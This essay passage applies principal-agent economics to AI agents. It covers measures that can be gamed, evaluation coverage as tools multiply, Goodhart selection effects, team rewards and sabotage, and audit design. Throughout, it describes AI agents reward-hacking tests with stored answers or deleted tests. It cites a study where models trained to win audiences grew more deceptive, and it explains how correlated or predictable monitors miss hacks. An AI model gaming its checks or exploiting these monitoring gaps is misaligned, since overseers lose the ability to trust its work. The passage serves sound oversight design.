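A second measure can restore the whole surplus even if agents can game that one too. Suppose one set of tests gives a score of e₁ + 3e₂ and another gives e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is real work and e₂ is gaming. The firm pays 1.5 per point on the second set and deducts 0.5 per point on the first. Real work earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, while gaming earns 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the engineer does the ideal amount of real work and no gaming. The deduction works because a high score on the easily gamed tests, compared with the others, is a sign of gaming.

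This works because the two measures respond differently to gaming. Adding more tests with the same weakness would average out random error but leave the engineer's incentives unchanged. In general, removing the gain from n independent ways of gaming takes n + 1 measures that respond to them differently. Weights that cancel out this gain can also magnify random error, so a firm whose agents dislike risk may prefer weights that only partly cancel it.

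Exact cancellation can also fail when the engineer finds a new trick. If the trick raises the second score by 2 per unit of gaming, the same weights pay 1.5 for each unit. The engineer starts gaming again and the surplus falls to −0.625, whereas a bonus of 0.1 on the first set alone would have kept it at 0.05. Concealing the weights might slow this adaptation, though it would also make pay less predictable. A principal that doesn't know what tricks exist cannot calculate the weights needed for cancellation.

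Principals also have to pay for new measures. Thiele's *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* compares a principal who invests in additional measures with one who delegates that job to a supervisor. Delegation is better when the freely available measure is distorted enough, at least when the agent is indifferent to risk and has limited money.

### Do AI agents outgrow their evaluations?

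Wang and Huang argue that AI developers cannot keep up by adding measures. In their model, the quality of a piece of work has N aspects, and the evaluation covers only K of them. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N. A proportion λ of its behaviour follows the score, and the rest follows the principal's aims as far as the agent has absorbed them in training. It follows from these assumptions that the agent puts too little effort into the aspects outside the evaluation, which restates Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about unmeasured tasks.

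Wang and Huang add a calculation that a developer can make before releasing an agent. For each aspect, it compares the weight in the reward with the weight the principal would give it. For example, if the reward gives more weight to pleasing the user than the principal would, the calculation predicts that the agent will flatter the user. The developer can read the reward's weights from many AI reward models but has to estimate the principal's weights from experts or users, and the prediction can be no better than that estimate.

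Their more striking claim is that coverage falls towards zero as agents gain tools, such as web browsers and databases. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that affect each other. With T tools, and a share α of pairs that interact, the number of aspects is at least

T + α·T(T − 1)/2.

If every pair of tools interacts, testing each tool and each pair takes 55 checks for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. A developer that can run ten checks per tool could cover everything at 10 tools but only about 20% at 100. As tools are added, coverage approaches zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

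Almost all of this argument depends on α, the share of tool pairs that interact, staying constant. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by arguing that tools which never interacted would be no more useful together than apart. That rules out zero interaction, but not interaction that grows slowly. If each tool exchanges data with only five others, 100 tools create 350 things to check and 1,000 create 3,500, so ten checks per tool would always be enough. Even a constant α makes little practical difference if it is small. With one pair in ten interacting, 100 tools create 595 things to check, which 1,000 checks can still cover. But problems that arise only when three or more tools combine would make the total grow faster than Wang and Huang assume. Developers can influence this growth by restricting which tools may pass data to which others.

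Falling coverage also does not necessarily mean growing harm. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking grows "structurally and without bound", but the result they cite for this step shows only that some distortion exists, not that it increases as coverage falls. A simple case meets their assumptions but contradicts this step. In this case, all aspects are equally valuable, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward weights the evaluated aspects correctly. The share of achievable value lost is then as follows.

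| Aspects evaluated | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 4% | 42% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 23% |

When the score drives half of an agent's behaviour (λ = 0.5), an evaluated aspect gets four times as much effort as any other. If the developer evaluates only one aspect in a hundred, that aspect takes about 4% of the total effort, and the others get nearly as much as they should. The loss is much larger when the score drives 90% of behaviour, but it also eventually shrinks as the evaluated share falls. Real agents could do worse, because the model includes only neglect, while a shortcut such as deleting a failing test does damage.

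A single score can depend on many aspects of quality. If the software firm could count the parcels that arrived on the promised day, the count would reflect every step that affected delivery. Wang and Huang also reject judging the whole result with a single score, on the grounds that one number can control only one aspect of quality. In the linear model, however, a single measure with g = 0 achieves the full surplus. Such a score is hard to find, and a longer list of scores does not necessarily come closer to it.

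They report no experiments but propose giving the same AI model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring its quality on aspects that the evaluation leaves out. Varying how many of the tools interact would also test the assumption about α.

### When the highest scores are the worst

Selection can favor hacks even if no agent responds to the reward. Suppose an AI agent makes several independent attempts at a repair, and the software firm keeps the one that passes the most tests. One attempt in 1,000 uses stored answers and passes all ten tests, while honest attempts never pass more than nine. With 10 attempts, the firm keeps a hack about 1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, it keeps one about 63% of the time, although the tests and the agent's tendency to cheat haven't changed.

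*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome of selecting for high scores depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. The paper writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is an independent error. If both are normally distributed, large errors are so rare that choosing higher scores continues to raise the expected true value. The correlation between score and true value weakens among the top scorers, but very slowly.

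The result changes if the errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose true value lies between 0 and 1, and the chance of an error of size x falls in proportion to x⁻⁵. Errors above a large threshold then exceed it by a third of the threshold on average. Candidates with value 1 need an error of at least 9 to reach a score of 10, and those that reach it score 13 on average. Candidates with value 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that reach a score of 10 average about 13.3. Among candidates above 10, a higher score is therefore a sign of lower value.

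In this case, selecting more strictly at first raises the average value of those selected, then lowers it until selection is no better than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for when the harm can begin. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

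These limits do not apply to every measure with large errors. When true value also follows a power law and extreme values are more common than extreme errors, the top scorers are the best. When extreme errors are much more common, strict selection eventually backfires, but in one example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate, this happens only when selecting about the top one in four million. To know which case applies, a principal would need data on the largest errors, which are rare by definition.

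Choosing the option that scores highest on a measure can be worse than choosing at random if the measure's errors depend on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options produce the most extreme errors, so the expected true value of the top scorers falls without limit. They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the system has shown. The measure underestimated this shift, yet its correlation with the user's true satisfaction was 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the system. The version with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 but had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the top-scoring option can be very poor even when the measure correlates strongly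 with true value.

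## What changes when several agents share a reward or compete for it?

When several people and AI agents build something together, the principal may see only what the team delivers, not each member's contribution. It can pay everyone according to the joint result, or it can compare the agents and pay the better ones more. Sharing the reward weakens each agent's reason to work, while competing for it gives each agent a reason to harm the others. In *Should they compete or should they cooperate?* (2024), Martimort, Fleckinger and Roux review five decades of theory on this choice. According to that theory, the better option depends on the work, what the principal can observe and how the agents behave towards each other.

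### Free riding on a shared reward

Suppose two engineers put efforts e₁ and e₂ into a product worth e₁ + e₂, and effort costs each of them e²/2. The surplus is highest when both efforts are 1. The product is then worth 2 and the effort costs 1 in total, so the surplus is 1.

If the engineers split the proceeds equally, each bears the whole cost of an extra hour but receives half of what it produces. The first engineer maximises

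(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2

and stops at an effort of 0.5, as does the second. The product is worth 1, the effort costs 0.25, and the surplus falls to 0.75. Economists call this free riding. An 80–20 split is worse, with a surplus of 0.66, and larger teams lose more. Ten engineers with equal shares would each put in an effort of 0.1 and produce a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that if pay can depend only on total output and the members share exactly that output, no rule for dividing it makes efficient effort by everyone an equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in full. Suppose one member slacks and output falls by a small amount ε. Nobody can tell who was responsible, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. At the efficient level of effort, slacking that reduces output by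 ε saves the slacker effort worth almost exactly ε. In a team of two, total pay must therefore fall by about 2ε, but the team has only ε less to share. The proof also covers rules with sudden jumps, such as a large bonus for reaching a target.

The remedy is to let an outsider keep whatever the team isn't paid. Suppose an owner pays each of two engineers 0.8 if the product is worth at least 2, and nothing otherwise. If both work fully, each gains 0.3 (0.8 in pay minus 0.5 for effort) and the owner keeps 0.4. If either slacks even slightly, neither is paid. Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms with outside owners over partnerships, which divide everything among the people who do the work.

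The owner's promise has two weaknesses. The first is that both engineers doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because if one does nothing, the other would have to put in an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.8. The second is that the owner profits from a near miss, because she pays nobody if the product is worth only 1.9. An engineer who cuts his effort from 1 to 0.9 loses 0.8 in pay and saves about 0.1 in effort costs, so a secret payment of 0.75 from her would persuade him to do it. She would then keep 1.15 instead of 0.4. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argue in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that such temptations can make the scheme unbelievable, and they offer this as a reason why firms more often pay for supervision, although the scheme would save that expense.

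A team can sometimes do without the outsider if the principal measures its output in more than one way. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, an efficient rule that pays out everything almost always exists when

(total number of choices the members make)/(n − 1) < m,

where n is the number of members and m the number of dimensions in which the principal measures output. If ten members each choose one level of effort, the left side is 10/9, so two dimensions are enough. Two members need three. One dimension is never enough, which agrees with Holmstrom's theorem.

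Dislike of risk can also help. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract that fines all members but one when output is low. The spared member can receive the fines, so the team still gets its whole output. If nobody knows in advance who will be spared, members who fear a loss more than they value an equal gain have a reason to work. However, the contract punishes people who did nothing wrong, which a firm might find hard to defend to its staff.

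### Sharing a reward that agents can game

Holmstrom's obstacle concerns money, but a reward in AI training is only a number, and Bergemann and colleagues note that raising it need not cost the principal anything. A developer can therefore give every AI agent a reward equal to the team's whole output. In the example, each agent would then maximise e₁ + e₂ minus its own cost and choose an effort of 1, and no outsider would have to cover the difference.

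But full credit also gives every agent the full incentive to game the measure. In the earlier linear model, where gaming raises the score as easily as real work, the best bonus rate was 0.5. Two agents who split their joint score equally each face that rate, which yields a surplus of 0.25 per agent. If each received credit for the whole score, the rate would be 1 and the surplus would be zero. In this model, the free riding that comes from sharing causes no loss, because it reduces gaming as much as work.

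A shared reward also affects how team members respond when one of them games a measure. Suppose an engineer in the software firm notices stored test answers in an AI agent's code. If each is rewarded for its own score, the engineer loses nothing by objecting. If they share a bonus for tests passed, objecting lowers the engineer's own pay. If the shared bonus instead depended on parcels arriving on time, the engineer would have a reason to object, because the stored answers would reduce the bonus. Shared rewards therefore suit measures that are hard to game, because with a weak measure they discourage team members from objecting to the gaming.

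### Ranking and sabotage

Lazear and Rosen (1981) showed in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* that pay by rank can produce the same efficient effort as pay by individual output when workers are indifferent to risk. Some workers who dislike risk even prefer pay by rank, and shared luck may be one reason. Suppose a test server slows down at random and shifts every agent's score by the same amount, with a variance of 4, while independent luck adds a variance of 1 to each score. Each score then has a variance of 5, but the gap between two agents' scores has a variance of only 2 because the server's effect cancels out.

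Without the server problem, a single score would have a variance of 1 and the gap would still have a variance of 2, so ranking would make pay more random. This is what Holmstrom meant by "Competition per se is worthless". In his analysis, comparing agents helps only when one agent's result gives information about another's circumstances.

Ranking agents against each other does not remove the incentive to game the measure, even when they all game it in the same way. If two agents use the same trick, both scores rise and neither agent gets ahead, but the first to stop would fall behind. Both therefore keep putting effort into a trick that no longer benefits either of them.

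An agent can also win by making its rival worse. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that when firms reward workers by comparison, smaller differences in pay reduce such uncooperative behaviour and some levelling of wages is efficient. A small extension of the earlier example shows how much smaller the prize may have to be. Let w be what each point of lead over the rival is worth to an agent. Real work e costs e²/2, and s units of damage to the rival's output cost s²/(2k), so damage is cheaper when k is higher. The agent does w units of work and kw units of damage, and the surplus per agent is

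w(1 − k) − w²(1 + k)/2.

The best incentive is w = (1 − k)/(1 + k), which equals 1 if sabotage is impossible. If k is 0.5, the best w falls to one third, and an employer who kept w at 1 would lose 0.25 per agent. If k is 1 or more, the employer does best to offer no prize.

In the software firm, where an engineer and an AI agent write the tests for each other's code, ranking them against each other would at least stop them from settling for weak tests. Each would now gain by writing tests that the other fails. Strict tests would serve the firm's customers, but a test that rejects correct code would help its writer's ranking just as much. The firm would need somebody outside the contest to decide which failed tests were fair. It would also have to consider whether the two might agree to go easy on each other or might make false accusations.

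Sabotage can occur without any formal contest. An owner who learns that one member of a team is more productive may redesign everyone's pay, which can give teammates a motive to spoil each other's work and so influence what she learns. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010) shows that committing to pay everyone the same removes this motive, and that the owner can gain from the commitment even if the members differ in ability and contribution. She has to commit before she sees the results and keep to it afterwards.

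### AI models trained to win an audience

Competition for an audience can reward deception even if nobody harms a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated readers, each an instance of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini given a different biography, gave their thoughts on the two versions and picked the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning version. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the readers' thoughts.

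El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, using GPT-4o to check the messages against the product description, biography or article they were based on. The results for text feedback were as follows.

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained model | Type of falsehood | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
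| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description named no material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The prompts had told the models to stay truthful. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in the posts.

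The abstract compares a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these Llama results come from different training methods. The sales figure comes from the simpler method, under which deception rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% figure comes from training with text feedback. The election figures combine results from different models. The "increase in sales" also measures how far the share of contests won exceeded 50%, not growth in the number of goods sold.

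In two cases, success and dishonesty did not rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but hardly more successful. Under the simpler method, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, and the model won 50.1% of its contests. El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, so part of the change could come from the additional training itself rather than the pursuit of approval. An experimenter could separate the two by training a third model on versions picked at random.

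The gain in persuasiveness is better established, at least for one task. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its result with simulated readers.

Neither the simulated nor the human audience could penalize invented details, because they saw only the message, not the facts behind it. A developer who has the product description could check each pitch against it and discard the false ones before the audience votes. Training would then reward invention less, though the model might still learn to make false claims that the check misses.

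### Rewarding two agents by the gap between them

Bergemann and colleagues designed a competition for a principal who doesn't know the right answer. Two agents know it, but each has a bias that the principal cannot see. Suppose two AI agents estimate the delivery time of a parcel that will take 10 days. One is biased 2 days late and the other 2 days early, so without the competition they answer 12 and 8. Each agent's loss is the squared difference between the answer it gives and the answer it prefers.

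Suppose the principal now deducts 4.5 times the square of the gap between the two answers from each agent's reward. The principal needs to see only the gap to calculate this penalty. Each agent moves its answer towards the other's until moving further would reduce its own reward, and they answer 10.2 and 9.8. A heavier penalty would bring both answers closer to 10.

An equal penalty works here because the two biases cancel out. If the agents leaned 1 day late and 2 days early, the same penalty would lead them to answers around 9.5. A principal who knew that the second bias is always opposite to the first and twice as large could correct for this by deducting about 2.8 times the squared gap from the first agent's reward and 6.2 times from the second's. They would then answer 10.15 and 9.85. In the general version, the reward formula calculates both biases from the size of the gap and offsets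 each of them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the agents' answers are the only equilibrium and that the principal can make the remaining error as small as she likes.

The proof requires a known one-to-one curve linking the two agents' biases, on which a larger bias in one direction goes with a larger bias in the opposite direction. If both agents lean 2 days late, both answer 12. Because their answers match, neither loses any reward, and the principal sees them agree on a wrong answer. If one leans 2 days late and the other 1, the equal penalty brings both answers to around 11.5.

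This condition is hard for AI agents to meet, because two models that learned from similar data, or from reviewers with similar tastes, may well be biased in the same direction. Bergemann and colleagues describe the best way to couple rewards without a known curve as an open problem, and they have a proof but no experiment. Before relying on the scheme, a principal would need to measure how the two biases are related, using questions with known answers.

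### Institutions described in a prompt

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested how AI models respond to purely verbal changes in the rules of a game. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with two players and two options. Of these, 490 are Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In one, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Another 379 are games of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and disaster follows if neither does.

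Fifteen models, each playing against copies of itself, reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases overall, 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 77% of the Chicken games. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, reaching it in 87% of cases, while Qwen3 30B reached it in 33%.

For six of the models, the researchers then added a paragraph to the scenario that described one of five classical mechanisms:

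- messages that the players exchange before they choose
- a binding contract that fixes what they will do
- a contract with penalties for a player who breaks it alone
- payments between the players that depend on their choices
- a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each.

All five mechanisms raised the share of best outcomes above the 62% baseline. The gains ranged from 3 percentage points for binding contracts to 31 for the mediator, and they varied as much between models as between mechanisms. DeepSeek V3.2 improved by 31 points on average and Qwen3 30B by 26, but GPT-5 Mini improved by only 4, although its score of 84% was among the highest.

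In Chicken, contracts and messages made the worst outcome, a crash in which neither player gives way, more common. Crashes occurred in 6% of games at baseline, 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. A player who learns that the other will give way does best by pressing on, and when both copies of a model reason like this, they crash. A contract that actually bound the players to give way would have made these crashes impossible.

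The main weakness of a mechanism that exists only in a prompt is that no one enforces the contract or collects the penalty. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. A real fine of 3 for any defection would leave a lone defector with 2 and make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did. An agent trained under that fine would lose reward each time it defected. A fine that is only described in a prompt changes behaviour only if the model treats the fine as real and acts on the payoffs in the story.

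The mediator may also have succeeded for a simpler reason. Developers train AI models to follow instructions, and a recommendation from a trusted third party is close to being one. Wording alone had large effects elsewhere in the study. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models made the self-interested choice about 91% of the time. A model this sensitive to presentation might cooperate when it reads about a mediator but defect when another agent describes the same situation as a table of numbers. To find out whether penalties or payments work as mechanisms, an experimenter would have to deduct them from the agents' actual rewards over many rounds of training.

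## How often must work be audited, and who checks the auditors?

A penalty deters gaming only if someone detects the gaming often enough. Detection usually requires an audit, a closer and more expensive check that the principal applies to some of the work. The share of work that needs auditing depends on how much agents gain by gaming, how much they lose if caught, and how often audits miss hacks.

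### The deterrence condition

Suppose a hack earns an engineer in the software firm 10 more than honest work would. If the firm detects it, he gives back the 10 and pays a fine of 40. With a chance of detection p, gaming earns him on average

10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p,

so it stops paying once p reaches 0.2. For any gain G and any fine F on top of it, the condition is

p ≥ G/(G + F).

Audits also miss some hacks. If the firm audits a randomly chosen share a of the work, and an audit detects a share d of the hacks in the work it covers, then the chance of catching a given hack is p = a·d. To reach p = 20%, the firm must audit 40% of the work if audits detect half of the hacks they cover, or 25% if they detect 80%.

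Auditing all work at the same rate is wasteful when some hacks gain more than others. Under the same fine, deterring a hack that gains 40 takes a 50% chance of detection, so the firm would have to audit every piece of work where such a hack is possible. Auditing about 5% is enough where a hack gains only 1.

The choice of work to audit also has to be unpredictable. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes software that assigns audits to AI agents at random, on the grounds that predictable audits are no better than none against a reward-hacking agent.

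### Why large penalties cannot replace frequent audits

With a fine of 990, the required chance of detection falls to 1%, and the firm needs to audit only 2% of the work. The classic source for the idea that larger penalties allow fewer audits is Becker's model of crime and punishment (1968). Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, notes that a society with large penalties can have almost no crime and almost no enforcers, provided every crime is detectable.

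Auditors make mistakes. Suppose 2% of audits of honest work wrongly end in a fine. With a fine of 40 and audits of 40% of the work, honest agents lose 0.32 per piece of work on average. With a fine of 990 and audits of 2%, they lose 0.40. The larger fine also concentrates the loss on one honest piece of work in 2,500, whose author loses 990. People who dislike risk may then demand higher pay, or avoid work that auditors find hard to judge. More accurate audits would reduce the average loss, whatever the fine.

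Agents can also pay only limited penalties. If the engineer can pay at most 20 on top of the gain, the required chance of detection is one in three, and the firm must audit two-thirds of the work. Losing a good job can be a further penalty. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* applies this idea to AI agents that keep their memory, budget and permissions from one task to the next, and calculates how much such an agent must value its future for the threat of replacement to deter slack work. But the calculation assumes slack work always leads to replacement and honest failure never does, so it understates how much checking a principal needs.

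A developer can set a penalty of any size in an AI agent's training, but the agent learns only from the penalties it receives. If each hack has a 1% chance of detection, an agent that hacks 100 times has a 37% chance of never being caught, in which case training will have reinforced the hack every time. With a 20% chance of detection, the probability of never being caught falls to about two in ten billion.

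Finally, managers may be unwilling to impose a severe penalty. Suppose the firm always takes back the gain but imposes the fine of 40 in only one proven case out of four. The average fine is then 10, the required chance of detection rises to 50%, and the firm must audit everything. If a larger fine makes managers even more reluctant, it may deter less than a small one that they always impose.

### Several checks on the same work

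A principal can detect more hacks by applying several checks to the same work. If three checks each catch half of all hacks and their errors are independent, all three miss a given hack with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. Together they catch 87.5%. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* gives the general formula for K independent checks that detect a false claim with probabilities s₁ to s_K:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_K).

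Three copies of the same check miss the same hacks, so together they still catch only half. Many real combinations fall between identical and fully independent checks, because some hacks are harder for every check to catch. Suppose half of all hacks are crude and half are subtle, and each check catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each check still catches half overall. Three of them catch 99.9% of the crude hacks but 27% of the subtle ones, or about 64% in total. An agent that can choose its hack will choose a subtle one, so deterrence depends on the 27% figure. The firm would have to audit 74% of the work with all three checks, compared with 23% if the checks were fully independent.

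Even independent checks are not always worth combining. To reach a 20% chance of detection, the firm can apply one check to 40% of the work, which takes 40 checks per 100 pieces, or all three to 23% of the work, which takes about 69. When the only aim is deterrence, applying one check to more of the work takes fewer checks than applying several to less of it. Combining checks makes sense when one missed hack could do serious damage, or when a single check is so weak that applying it to everything would still not deter gaming.

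*Incentive-Responsive Agents* also claims that the share of false claims among all claimed successes cannot exceed the chance that every check misses, which is 12.5% in the example. This limit holds for undetected false claims as a share of all claims, but not as a share of accepted claims. If 800 of 1,000 claims are false, 100 of them pass all three checks along with the 200 true ones, so a third of the accepted claims are false.

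The paper assumes independence without measuring it, though it acknowledges that the assumption fails if an agent can influence which check it faces. In its simulation, replacing a review based on several metrics with one based on a single metric raised the gaming rate only from 11.5% to 11.7%. In its 240 runs with real AI models, the rate of false claims was at most 1.7% in any condition, too low to compare checks.

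AI reviewers with the same or similar training may well miss the same hacks. The software firm can measure this overlap by planting 200 known hacks and counting how many get past all three reviewers. If each reviewer misses half the hacks, the count would be about 25 with independent reviewers and 100 with identical ones.

The answer affects which checks the firm should buy. Suppose it can afford either three cheap reviewers that each catch half of all hacks or one expensive reviewer that catches 80%. If the cheap reviewers err independently, together they catch 87.5% of hacks and are the better choice. If they are copies of one another, they catch only 50%, and the expensive reviewer is much better. Checks of different kinds are more likely to make different errors. For example, the firm could run tests that the coder has never seen, inspect the record of what the AI agent did, and have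 a person read the code.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor can also have a reason not to report what it finds. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of one remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required since 1996 to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water.

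The rules allowed severe penalties. The regulator could revoke an auditor's certificate for inaccurate reports and close a plant that submitted no audit. Yet many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules in four ways:

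- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

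Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 73% of these plants just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges found 59% of plants above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

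The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for particles, while back-checks found 14% in that range. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come simply from the reform attracting more honest auditors.

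Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Nearly all the drop in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

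One explanation is that more honest reports gave a plant reason to clean up only if a penalty was likely to follow. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, but they argue that each would have been weak alone. Back-checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to please the plants that hire them, and auditors could collect higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped, but every plant in the reformed group received that change at the same time.

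The bonus was probably only part of the explanation. The most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements cost about 26,000. On these averages, an auditor would still have made 8,500 rupees more by inventing readings. Auditors may also have feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificates.

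The software firm's AI reviewer has the same conflict of interest as auditors under Gujarat's old rules, because its score rises with the pass rate of the code it approves. The firm could reward it for agreeing with back-checks and stop coders from choosing their reviewer.

### Paying a monitor to keep looking

Pollution varies from day to day, so an auditor in Gujarat could not guess what a back-check would find. Guessing is much easier when violations are rare, because a monitor who reports "nothing wrong" without looking will nearly always be right.

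In Rahman's example, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can give that answer without looking. On a flat wage he has no reason to lie, but none to count the money either. Rahman proposes that Ann secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he reports none. Bob then has to count the money to know which answer will earn him his wage.

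A second example shows how large the payments must be. An owner secretly tells a worker to work 90% of the time and to shirk 10% of the time. A monitor can watch, at a cost of 1, to find out whether the worker is working or shirking. The owner pays the monitor 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking. If the monitor watches, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after the cost. If he doesn't watch and always gives either one of the two answers, he also earns 1 on average. Raising both payments slightly makes watching the better choice.

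If the owner arranges shirking only 1% of the time, the payment for spotting it must rise to 100. Rahman proves that with large enough payments the owner can make arranged violations as rare as she likes. She cannot eliminate them, because if the worker always worked, the monitor would stop watching and the worker would then start to shirk. The owner loses some output when she arranges shirking, though Rahman suggests she could instead ask the worker to do something harmless, such as changing socks. The scheme also depends on secrecy, because the monitor would not need to watch if the worker told him about the instruction.

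Police departments, airport security agencies and retailers use similar methods. Rahman mentions wallets of marked money dropped near police officers, images of bombs superimposed on baggage scanner screens, and mystery shoppers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, occasionally includes images of known quality among those that workers judge.

### Planted flaws for AI reviewers

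The software firm could plant code containing stored test answers among the submissions its AI reviewer reads, then remove that code before the software reaches customers. If one submission in 100 has a planted flaw and the rest are sound, a reviewer that approves everything is right 99% of the time. If the firm follows Rahman's payment scheme, the reward for catching a planted flaw should be about 100 times the reward for correctly approving sound code.

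But under Ann's rule, Bob loses his wage if he reports a waiter's theft on a night when Ann took nothing. Similarly, a reviewer that loses reward whenever it objects to code without a planted flaw would learn to ignore real hacks. The firm should investigate such objections and reward those that prove correct. It should reward approval only when it has good evidence that the code is sound.

Planted flaws also let a firm estimate d, the share of hacks that an audit detects. A reviewer that catches 60 of 100 planted flaws has a detection rate of about 60%, with a margin of error of around 10 percentage points. If it also found 30 real hacks in the same period, the firm could estimate that there were about 50. Both estimates depend on planted flaws being as hard to find as real ones. If the planted ones are easier to find, the firm will audit too little and underestimate how much gaming it has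 missed.

The firm can also use known-bad tasks to check the agents that write the code. For example, it could ask an AI agent to repair a function whose tests contradict the written instructions, so that no honest repair can pass. A perfect score is strong evidence of a hack, and the firm can detect it without a reviewer. The scoring should reward an agent that reports the contradiction, because that is what the firm wants it to do.

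### Chains of ever costlier verifiers

Having people check everything is too expensive, so a firm might use a chain of reviewers. A cheap AI reviewer reads every submission, for 1 unit of cost each, and passes the most doubtful 10% to a stronger model, which costs 10 per submission. The stronger model passes the most doubtful 10% of those to a person, who costs 200 per submission. The average cost is 4 per submission, compared with 200 if the person read everything.

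However, the stronger model and the person see only what the cheap reviewer finds doubtful. If the cheap reviewer confidently approves half of all hacks, the chain can catch at most the other half, however careful the person is. The firm can fix this by also sending the person a random 1% of the submissions that the cheap reviewer approved, which adds about 1.8 to the average cost. The firm can also use these back-checks to reward the cheap reviewer for accuracy.

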